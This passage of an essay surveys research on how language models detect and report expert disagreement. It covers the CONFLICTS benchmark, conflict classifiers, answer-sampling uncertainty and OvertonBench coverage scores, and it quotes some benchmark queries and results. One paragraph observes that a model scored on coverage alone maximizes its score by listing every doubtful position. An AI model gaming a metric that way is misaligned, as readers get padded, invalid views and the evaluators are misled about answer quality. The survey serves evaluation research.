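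People's own views changed far less. The effects on belief in climate change were between 0.06 and 0.10, so the average reader would score higher than only 52% to 54% of the control group. The effect on worry was 0.05, and the message did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no difference. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of American studies, found similar effects of 0.56 on perceptions of the consensus and about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

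This result is a success for a model meant to tell readers what experts think. It is weaker support for the idea that readers will use the experts' division as evidence, since most of them learned the number but hardly changed their minds. Many may already have accepted that the climate is changing, which would leave little room for their views to change. The participants were volunteers recruited online, 68% had a university degree, and nine were from Lebanon, so the results don't describe whole countries.

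The message corrected misperceptions more among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists, who had more misperceptions to correct. This weakens the argument that a model should leave out how many experts agree because the figure would only persuade people who already share their view.

### When the evidence has overtaken the experts

The third argument for giving a verdict is that the evidence can favour one side far more than a count of experts does. An extreme case occurred in computer science in October 2026.

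3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, takes each number in turn, and sweeps through the rest from both ends looking for two others that cancel it. For $n$ numbers this takes about $n^2$ steps. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no method is substantially faster, meaning that none runs in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. A related hypothesis is that no method takes substantially fewer than $n^3$ steps for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

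Specialists used both as standard assumptions. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) lists them among the three main hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast computers can solve particular problems. Researchers proved many results of the form "if 3SUM is hard, this other problem is hard too". As recently as June 2025, *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (Abboud, Fischer and colleagues) described APSP as "hypothesized to require cubic time".

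Both hypotheses are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give methods that take $O(n^{1.9992})$ steps for 3SUM and $O(n^{2.9995})$ for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm while working on a question in cryptography, in a session with no human input. The two researchers then simplified and extended it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. (Later that month Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

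What should a model have said about 3SUM around 2024? The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch wrote a draft at about that time and published it unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He called the 3SUM hypothesis "widely believed", gave the reasons, and added his own opinion. Many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence. Unlike for P ≠ NP, there was no theorem showing that a faster method would have sweeping consequences.

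The first reason is weaker than it sounds. If the hypothesis is true, every search for a faster method must fail. If it is false, the searches still fail with some probability $q$, so their failure multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by $1/q$. Starting from even odds, $q = 0.1$ gives 91% confidence, but $q = 0.5$ gives only 67%. In hindsight $q$ was probably high, because the improvement is tiny and relies on special features of an algebraic identity from 1981, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities without success.

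The two hypotheses also had less independent support than they seemed to. Researchers had shown that a fast method for one problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for both 3SUM and APSP. They took this as a sign that the triangle problem must be hard, and many came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude then found a fast method for a lopsided version of it, and the same proofs showed that both hypotheses were false. Chan and colleagues had considered the versions for real numbers "even more believable", but these were refuted too, partly through a proof from the same paper.

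An honest answer before October 2026 could have fitted in a few lines:

> Nobody has proved that 3SUM needs about $n^2$ steps. Most specialists believe it does, mainly because nobody has found a much faster algorithm in decades of searching. Many other results depend on this being true.

This would have been accurate on the day and would have prepared the reader for what happened. The verdict "3SUM can't be solved in substantially less than $n^2$ steps" would have been false. A percentage would not have been better, since "widely believed" is not a count.

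A model that holds the proof is in a different position. It should say that the hypothesis is false, because the earlier belief was a judgement about evidence that the proof replaces:

> The 3SUM hypothesis is false. Specialists widely believed it until October 2026, when a paper gave a method that takes $O(n^{1.9992})$ steps. Lean has checked the proof. The method probably has no practical use yet.

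The last sentence matters to a programmer choosing code today, who should keep the old method. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps. That comparison ignores the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn are enormous.

The choice is harder when a model has an argument that nobody has checked. Suppose experts' belief justifies 95% confidence in a hypothesis, and a model produces a convincing-looking refutation 90% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 5% of the time when it is true. Its refutation multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by 18, lowering confidence in it to about 51%. The model should then report the experts' view, say that it has an argument against it, and ask for a check. If a formal check cuts the rate of false refutations to 1 in 10,000, a refutation that passes lowers confidence in the hypothesis to about 0.2%.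 These rates are invented, but they show why the model needs a check, and not just its own conviction, to justify a verdict.

This also limits the third argument. Anyone with the software can rerun a Lean proof, but no such check exists for GET, so a model's claim that NICE misread the trials only adds another reading to the dispute. If models could set aside the experts whenever their own reading seemed stronger, readers would again get a verdict whose basis they can't inspect. A model can still give its own assessment, as long as it labels it as its own and reports the experts' division beside it.

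Even after the refutation, an answer on this subject should give a verdict on some points and the spread of opinion on others. Faster methods for 3SUM don't carry over to every problem that researchers had tied to it. For instance, it is now an open question whether a computer can find three points on a line among $n$ points in a plane in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps. Specialists have proposed different replacements for the lost assumptions. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that no method for 3SUM beats $n^{1.5}$, at least until an AI system finds one that does. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest restricting the old hypotheses to "combinatorial" methods, which avoid the algebra behind the new result, or assuming that the balanced version of the triangle problem is hard. A model should state the refutation as fact and report these replacements as proposals.

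### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI turns such considerations into instructions in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version had separate headings for several relevant duties, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Express uncertainty" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

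The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Spec groups its guidance around five values so that models can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of these values bear directly on verdicts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about", and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

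The honesty value concerns the model's own uncertainty, so a model that is quite sure GET is harmful could truthfully say so and leave the reader unaware that specialists are divided. The value of human agency comes closer to requiring the model to show the spread of opinion, because a patient can't choose between positions she has never heard of. But that value also mentions acting, and a reader who gets five positions and no advice may find it harder to act.

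So the two values support reporting a real division, but they don't determine how much room a 2% minority should get. Worked examples could settle that, and the Spec contains many. Mowshowitz's main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already favor the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. He otherwise finds the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

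## How a model can tell that a question is contested

A model has to determine whether experts disagree before it answers, because setting out both sides at length misleads readers when experts agree, though it helps when they are split. If the model misjudges this, it may invent a debate, for instance by telling a parent that researchers are divided over whether vaccines cause autism. It may also hide a real disagreement, for instance by answering the question about GET with a bare "no".

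If contested questions are rare, even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 5% of questions are contested, and a model flags 90% of those but also 10% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 questions, it flags 45 contested ones and 95 uncontested ones, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real share would probably be higher for an assistant that doctors use than for one that mostly helps people write emails.

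### Why search results conflict

An assistant that searches before it answers often finds pages that differ from one another, and the right response depends on why they differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons into five types and describes how to answer in each case. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, came out of Google in June 2025 and contains 458 queries with about nine Google search results each.

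| Type | Example query | What the answer should do | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubts or alternatives | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Show the debate and summarise the viewpoints neutrally | 115 |
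| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent answer | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the page that is wrong | 5 |

Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query separately and then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They treated answers as complementary if one person could reasonably accept them all, and as conflicting if not. For example, buses are faster than cars in some cities and slower in others, so one person can accept both answers. The same test separates a real dispute about GET from a misunderstanding about what the term covers.

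The benchmark shouldn't treat "conflicting opinions or research outcomes" as a single type. The category includes questions of outlook ("Are humans fundamentally good or evil?"), contradictory findings ("Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?") and gaps in the historical record, such as where the hot dog comes from. The benchmark asks for a neutral summary in every case. That suits the question about good and evil, but it risks false balance on paracetamol, where a reader needs to know how many trials found an effect, how good they were, and whether specialists still disagree. Findings can also conflict without experts disagreeing, if everyone who has read all the trials draws the same conclusion. A classification meant for expert opinion would need to separate questions of value, conflicting findings, and disagreement that remains among experts who know the findings.

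The labels also describe disagreement among web pages rather than among experts. A linguist can see that two pages about fasting contradict each other, but not whether diabetes specialists are divided. Some of the queries come from an older dataset, ConflictingQA, whose questions include "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" Web pages disagree about this, but that is little evidence of whether geneticists or historians do. A high score on CONFLICTS therefore shows that a model reads search results well, but the model would also need good search results to recognise a dispute among experts.

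One question can also involve several types of conflict, but CONFLICTS allows only one label per query. A search about GET might return NICE's abandoned advice from 2007, pages that define the therapy differently, and statements from doctors who reject the current guideline. The misinformation label is particularly risky, because a model that mistakes a minority position for misinformation will leave it out, as instructed. The benchmark has only five examples of misinformation, so it can hardly test for this mistake.

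### How well models recognise the type

Cattan and colleagues first gave five models the queries, the search results and definitions of the conflict types, and asked them to identify the type of conflict for each query. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3% correct. GPT-4o got 59.2%, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, with 53.1%. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

They then had models write answers, and used another model as a judge of whether each answer did what its type called for. The plain prompt contained only the query and the search results. In a two-step version, the model predicted the type and then wrote its answer with the prediction in view. A third version supplied the true type. These are the percentages of answers that behaved as intended for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

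| Type | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | True type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With the plain prompt, the model handled only about a third of the conflicting-opinion queries properly. It could write such answers, since it did so 87.9% of the time when told that one was wanted. The statements in its one-sided answers were mostly accurate. Across all query types, the search results supported about 96% of the model's factual sentences, so checking its citations would not have revealed that it had left out a debate.

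The researchers read 40 of the failed answers by hand. In these answers, the model gave a single view or strongly favoured one when opinions conflicted. It also often hedged or listed several possible answers when there was no conflict or when some pages were merely out of date.

Predicting the type first improves one kind of error at some cost to the other, so whether it is worth doing depends on the mix of questions. Let $p$ be the share of conflicting-opinion queries, and suppose all the others are free of conflict. The prediction gains 37.1 points on the former and loses 3.7 on the latter, so it produces more good answers overall if

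$$37.1\,p > 3.7\,(1-p),$$

which means if $p$ is above about 9%. In CONFLICTS, $p$ is 42% on this reckoning, but its makers chose queries that were likely to cause conflict, and they warn that the mix doesn't match what search engines see. An assistant that mostly gets questions like the one about the Titanic might do better without the extra step. The 9% is rough, since the loss of 3.7 points comes from about six queries and could be chance. It also treats the two errors as equally bad, and hiding a medical dispute may well be worse than hedging about a date.

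### Newer models and cheaper classifiers

The best result on naming the type had risen to only 70.0% by October 2026. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, got this figure from Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the queries. The model scored lower, at 66.7%, on its default setting, which uses more thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% on the same queries, a little below its published result, perhaps because Google had changed the model since. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so the largest current models may do better.

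In a test on 96 queries without conflict, the newer model still assigned a quarter to one of the conflict types. Khatri and colleagues then rewrote one search result per query so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. The share with a conflict label rose to 72%, although the model correctly identified misinformation in only 52% of cases. One bad page among several that agree can therefore make a settled question look unsettled. Shuffling the pages also changed the predicted type for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when the researchers reran the same input.

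The paper's main subject is decision models, a cheaper tool that reads the text and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. The 11 tested were right on 50.0% to 67.0% of queries. All took under a second, and those that charged a fee cost 4 to 41 cents per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The probabilities are useful because they tend to be lower when the answer is wrong. When the most accurate decision model passed its least confident quarter of queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the pair scored 70.9%, about the same as Gemini alone, for 31% of the cost.

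Breaking the choice down into yes-or-no questions made all 11 decision models perform worse. One of the questions was whether all the search results could be correct. For topics on which opinions conflict, a model called Jev 1.13 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.69, nearly as high as the 0.81 it gave for complementary answers. It classified 89 of 102 conflicting-opinion queries as complementary information. An assistant that made this mistake would present a dispute as a case of "it depends", in which every expert is partly right. Asking first whether the topic had opposing views recovered most of Jev's lost performance, but no model did reliably better this way than with the single direct question.

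Khatri and colleagues also repeated the writing test, and their results suggest that the earlier figures shouldn't be taken too literally. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking handled 82.4% of conflicting-opinion queries as intended, while the original study had found 36.2% for the thinking version. They say their judge was more generous. Across all types, the share of good answers rose from 87.9% with the plain prompt to 91.6% with predicted types and 95.3% with true ones. Under a second judge, true types still improved the answers, but predicted types did not. So knowing the type helps, but it isn't clear that a prediction that is wrong three or four times in ten helps much. The judges in both studies also didn't see the search results, so they could tell whether an answer read like a debate, but not whether it had left out a position or made one up.

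Other classifiers compare pages in pairs. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each page, together with the query, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network compares the two lists and estimates whether the pages conflict and how. If the network's confidence is below 70%, a language model decides instead. The system correctly judged whether a pair conflicted 90.8% of the time, on test questions where GPT-4o had inserted most of the conflicts. It identified the type of conflict correctly only 74.3% of the time and did worst on conflicts of opinion, because the line between fact and opinion is often unclear.

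The system is 90.8% accurate on pairs of pages, but it would be less reliable on whole questions. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of the pairs that agree. Five search results make ten pairs, so if the errors were independent, five pages in full agreement would still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A detector that looks for any conflicting pair also doesn't distinguish one dissenting page out of five, which produces four conflicting pairs, from a 3–2 split, which produces six.

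*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a retrieved passage with the information already stored in the language model. This comparison could detect that the model has stored the 2007 advice on GET while the passage gives the 2021 advice. It can't show whether experts disagree, because the model and the passage may both reflect the same side of a dispute.

### Checking a claim against the literature

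Another approach is to search the research literature to judge a claim's status. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, built a program called ProClaim that returns one of three verdicts: SUPPORT, REFUTE or UNCERTAIN. They tested it on 718 claims from databases maintained by specialists in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The claims are narrow, for example that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star.

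ProClaim searches for papers, extracts the facts that bear on a claim, and stores each fact with its source and a label saying whether it supports the claim, counts against it or is neutral. A separate scorer then estimates whether the stored evidence is sufficient. If the score is below 0.8, the program searches again, for up to four rounds, basing each new search on the stored evidence.

This effort produced more accurate verdicts than a quick search. On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that the specialists had cited, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search engine. In both cases it returned REFUTE too often, because it treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as evidence against the claim. ProClaim, running on the same model, matched the databases on about 80% of one group of these claims and 78%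 of the other. Over all 718 claims it reached 73%, compared with 68% for two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex.

An UNCERTAIN verdict in this test records only that the program declined to decide. Every claim has a settled answer in the test's database, so the verdict always reflects a gap in what the program knew or found. For the claims about atomic nuclei, Ai and colleagues had removed those that a model could get right from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered UNCERTAIN to 95% of the rest without searching, and ProClaim to 36%. Both judged the same claims, so the difference can't be due to how much physicists disagree.

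For a claim such as "GET helps people with mild ME/CFS", the same verdict could mean that the program found nothing, weak evidence, or strong papers on both sides. ProClaim might be able to use its stored facts to distinguish these cases, since an empty record differs from one with ten facts for the claim and eight against. Testing this would require a database of claims on which specialists are known to disagree, but the five databases that Ai and colleagues used only record which claims specialists accept or reject.

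### Listing the disputes in advance

In a narrow field, people can write down the contested questions beforehand, so the model doesn't have to discover them. Chen did this for ME/CFS with the software ARCagent. Its registry contains four disputes: graded exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, the diagnostic criteria, and the name of the disease. For each dispute, it lists phrases that should trigger a check and each guideline's position. Patients rarely use clinical terms, so "can I exercise with ME/CFS" triggers the same check as a question that mentions graded exercise therapy.

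When a phrase matches, the software compares the positions of the retrieved guidelines. If they conflict, it instructs the model to report both and attribute each to its source, and it shows the user the two passages side by side. If they agree, it tells the model that they agree. When no phrase matches, the software ranks passages about disputes lower, so that someone who asks about pacing, which is uncontroversial, isn't given material on the dispute over graded exercise therapy (GET).

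On questions about conflicting guidelines, ARCagent's answers covered 92.5% of the points that Chen listed as necessary, compared with 86.2% for a version that simply retrieved documents first. But general models without the software did nearly as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4%, and Grok-4.20, the model ARCagent runs on, scored 87.6%. These disputes are well known, and a strong model's training data probably includes many discussions of them. A registry may be more useful for obscure disputes, but someone has to know about a dispute before listing it.

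Anyone can open the registry and see why a question counts as contested, but its entries also depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them. ARCagent reduces each guideline's position to a broad direction, and it lists IQWiG as disagreeing with NICE on GET, although IQWiG declined to recommend anything. A registry of expert opinion would need an entry for "undecided".

### Disagreement among answers as a shortcut

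Asking a model the same question ten times, or asking ten different models, takes less work than consulting registries or searching the literature, and disagreement among the answers may be a sign that experts disagree. A model learns from text that experts wrote, so if they are split, its answers might be split too.

The usual measure of the spread in repeated answers is their entropy,

$$U = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k,$$

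where $P_k$ is the share of answers that give conclusion $k$. It is zero when all the answers agree, and with two possible conclusions it is highest when they split evenly. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give an example of an even split. They asked a model ten times how energy changes form when someone turns on a battery-powered torch. Five answers began with chemical energy, which is correct, and five with electrical energy. The entropy is the same as if physicists were evenly divided, but the model simply didn't reliably know that batteries store chemical energy.

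Nan and colleagues also asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, who took over that July. The answers differed because the question is vague, even though the historical record is clear. To identify such cases, the researchers had a second model read all ten answers and label the cause of the spread as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. The labels seem informative, since rewording a question to make it clearer greatly reduced the spread when the label was ambiguity but had little effect when it was missing knowledge. But no label covers expert disagreement. It is also absent from *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), which divides a model's uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the program picks words. That randomness alone makes the spread an unreliable measure,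 because an operator who sets the temperature close to zero will get ten nearly identical answers about GET.

Agreement among the answers is just as hard to interpret. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The models were small, with around eight billion parameters, so larger ones should make fewer such mistakes. But samples from one model share the errors it has learned, much as the followers in Goldman's example share their guru's errors. If a model's training text mostly gives one side of a dispute, its answers could be unanimous on a question that divides specialists.

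Wang and colleagues found a partial remedy. When the eight answers agreed, they searched for evidence against the shared conclusion, added it to the prompt, and asked again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. The evidence seems to have made the difference, since on MedQA an instruction to play devil's advocate without such evidence changed none of the 746 unanimous votes.

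A changed answer is still weak evidence of a mistake, because most of the unanimous answers were already right. With a neutral instruction on MedQA, 12.0% of the 100 wrong answers and 3.6% of the 646 right ones changed, which is about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. The same procedure might help to find contested questions, since a search for opposing evidence should turn up serious papers if a real dispute exists. Exam questions can't be used to test whether the procedure would do this, because they have agreed answers.

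Asking several models avoids some of the shared errors, but their answers may then differ because of differences between the models themselves. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers read 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every call for qualities such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. Across 13 measures, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged only 0.52. It ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the share of words in the managers' answers that gave specific information.

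Disagreement between the models had no significant relationship with how much analysts' next forecasts differed, how wrong those forecasts were, trading volume, price swings or the gap between buying and selling prices. If the models had disagreed because a call was ambiguous, investors and analysts should have disagreed more about it too.

Some of the models' disagreements did not come from ambiguity. When the researchers asked for a count of specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, the typical count ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another. In other cases the models interpreted the text the same way but applied different definitions. When Best Buy's managers discussed tariffs on a November 2024 call, OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave the call 0.00. Asking the models how sure they were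 didn't help. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and pairs of models agreed slightly less when both were confident.

This is indirect evidence about expert disagreement. Analysts forecast earnings, and a disagreement between two models about a company's integrity gives analysts no particular reason to disagree about its earnings. Averaging the spread over 13 measures could also have hidden a link that holds for one or two of them. The models were inexpensive ones from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less, though still substantially. A more direct test would use questions that experts have answered in polls. Until such a test succeeds, getting different answers from a model on different tries is a reason to search for a dispute but does not justify reporting one.

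### Models that take sides when they judge

A model may treat a question as open when answering it but pick a side when given another task. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on about 900 questions that have two defensible answers. In one role, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In another, it judged short arguments for each side, either scoring each one separately from 0 to 10 or comparing them, with ties allowed. In a third, two copies of the model debated and a third copy decided who had won.

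The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but took sides much more often as judges and in debates. Models deciding debates tended to stick with the side they had favoured at the start. Judges also seemed to reward good reasoning and presentation, so a model may prefer one argument without treating the conclusion as settled. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with a single word, such as "yes" or "no", the judge gave both sides very low scores.

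Even the neutrality of the direct answers depended on the prompt. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt offered a neutral answer as an option. Similarly, in CONFLICTS, a model wrote far more balanced answers when the prompt stated that opinions conflicted. Developers who want a model to report disputes should at least make sure its instructions allow it to answer that experts disagree.

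Most of the 900 questions divide the public, such as whether it is rude to bite one's nails or whether someone was wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift. Only 84 are unsolved scientific problems, and for some of those, such as whether there are parallel universes, experts may not know the answer rather than disagree about it. So the study doesn't show how models judge arguments that divide experts.

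If language models take sides on contested questions, post-training could spread the habit whenever a model scores the answers, because even a mild preference for one side can nearly eliminate answers that favour the other. The trained model could then give a verdict even if it could once tell that the question was contested.

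## Whether every defended position appears in the answer

A model can report that experts disagree and still leave out some of their positions. For example, an answer on GET might set out NICE's view and that of NICE's critics but omit the third position, IQWiG's judgement that nobody can yet weigh the benefits against the harms, and a reader would have no way to notice the omission.

### Which positions an answer should contain

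Sorensen and colleagues call a response Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer. They call an answer *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, for instance on safety grounds.

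This definition needs changing before it can be applied to experts. It treats popular support as enough to make an answer reasonable, so creationism qualifies wherever many people believe it, regardless of what biologists think. Replacing "the population" with "the relevant specialists" fixes this, but somebody still has to decide how many specialists make a significant swath. On a panel of 40, a lone dissenter is 2.5% of the group, so the dissent would appear in every answer with a 2% cut-off but in none with a 5% cut-off.

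The condition about evidence is no easier to apply, because specialists often disagree about what counts as suggestive. NICE's critics think the trials support GET, while IQWiG set most of them aside.

A position that fails both conditions can also be true, so a list of every expert position may not include the right one. In 2024, a complete list of reasonable answers might have left out the view that 3SUM has a substantially faster method, because that view had little evidence behind it and probably few supporters.

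A simpler rule for a report of expert opinion is to state which experts it covers and include every position held by at least a stated number of them. The cut-off is still arbitrary, but readers can see it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for the public, in which researchers survey people, group similar answers, then run a second poll on which answers are reasonable and set a minimum level of support. They warn that an approach relying on expert annotators may be hard to scale.

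### Coverage and validity as formulas

Let $H$ be the set of positions that the group really holds and $M$ the set of positions in the model's answer. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}.$$

Suppose experts hold five positions on a question, and a model lists four of them plus two that no expert holds. Its coverage is 4/5, or 0.80, and its validity is 4/6, or 0.67.

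Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that coverage means little without validity, because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views. Suppose the model in the example adds a seventh position with probability $q$ of being real. Coverage cannot fall, but expected validity becomes $(4+q)/7$, which is an improvement only if $q$ is above two thirds. A model scored on coverage alone therefore maximizes its score by listing every position it can generate, however doubtful.

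Both figures also depend on how finely someone divides the positions. If a judge decides that the missing fifth position is a version of one the model did list, coverage rises from 0.80 to 1.00 though the answer hasn't changed. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing duplicates before counting, so that two paraphrases aren't counted as two perspectives. Models may do this poorly. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from the debating site Kialo and discussions on Reddit, found that they overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify concessions. For example, a doctor who writes "exercise helps some patients, but I wouldn't prescribe a fixed programme" holds one position, but a careless judge would count two.

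The set $H$ can come from a survey or from what people have already written. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that extracts individual opinions from natural crowd discussions and groups them. A model then judges which groups of opinions an answer expresses. The same method could work on journal articles and commentaries, though it would miss specialists who don't publish on the question.

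So far researchers have hardly measured whether answers cover the positions experts hold. Wu and Bodhwani looked for work on pluralism published up to October 2026 and found only four papers on Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used the views of a whole population as the reference, rather than looking separately at those of a subgroup.

### OvertonBench

One of those four papers, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), introduced OvertonBench, in which the people who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 were about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft.

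Each participant considered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and read answers from eight language models. They then rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 to 5.

Software then grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. Of the statements they voted on, participants approved of 85% from their own group and 49% from other groups, so the groups' views differ but overlap.

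The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it:

| | All viewpoints count equally | Weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary answer that covers only the largest viewpoint | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
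| Viewpoints covered by at least one of the eight | 0.687 | 0.768 |

On the weighted measure, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. So the models often failed to represent the most common view, as well as rare ones.

The gun control question shows how the two measures differ. Participants fell into six groups. About 61% wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that covers only those two of the six viewpoints scores 0.33 when all viewpoints count equally and about 0.66 when they are weighted by group size. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

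At least some of the seven answers about gun control probably mentioned the case for stricter laws. They may well have presented it next to the opposing case, so that supporters of stricter laws didn't feel the answer as a whole represented them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, raise this problem with the automated version of the benchmark, whose scoring instructions often favour an answer with one stance over one that sets out several. An answer that accurately listed all six views on gun control could in principle score zero.

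Counting viewpoints equally can also give a low score to an answer that covers the views of most participants. On gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 viewpoints among about 60 people. The published weights imply that two viewpoints accounted for 82% of the participants, so the other 11 must have had one holder each. All eight models covered at least two viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the two large groups and scored 0.154, although it left out only 11 people.

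### Newer models and what the scores say about experts

Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings that participants would give. When they replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, the resulting ranking of the eight models had an average correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from human ratings alone. On the 15 political questions, the predicted scores were 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came last of 11 models. These figures are rough, since the prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 higher than its human score, an error as large as most of the gaps between models.

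Fu and colleagues changed the scoring instructions to ask whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view. The new scores aren't comparable with the original ones, but the change tests whether the low scores came only from the wording of the original instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 across all 60 questions, even though the prompt asked it for several perspectives. So answers seem to leave out many views, unless the automated judge is too strict. Models released since then may do better.

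None of this measures how well models cover expert positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues excluded questions that need specialist knowledge. Models might do better on expert disputes, since specialists publish their positions and reasons. General models did well on Chen's questions about ME/CFS, for instance, though those disputes are well known. But models might also do worse, because specialists distinguish positions that a layperson would treat as the same, so there are more positions to cover.

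The method would transfer to GET more easily than the scores would. Neurologists, psychiatrists and trial researchers could vote on each other's statements about it, and software could group them by their votes, so nobody would have to decide the camps in advance. But with only a few dozen specialists, single-person groups would be an even bigger problem.

The rise from 0.39 to 0.687 when all eight models' answers are pooled is encouraging because it suggests that different models leave out different views. Some of the rise is probably luck, since many groups' average ratings must lie close to the cutoff of 4, and eight answers have a better chance than one of producing a rating above it, even if the models are equally good.

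### Arguments that models leave out

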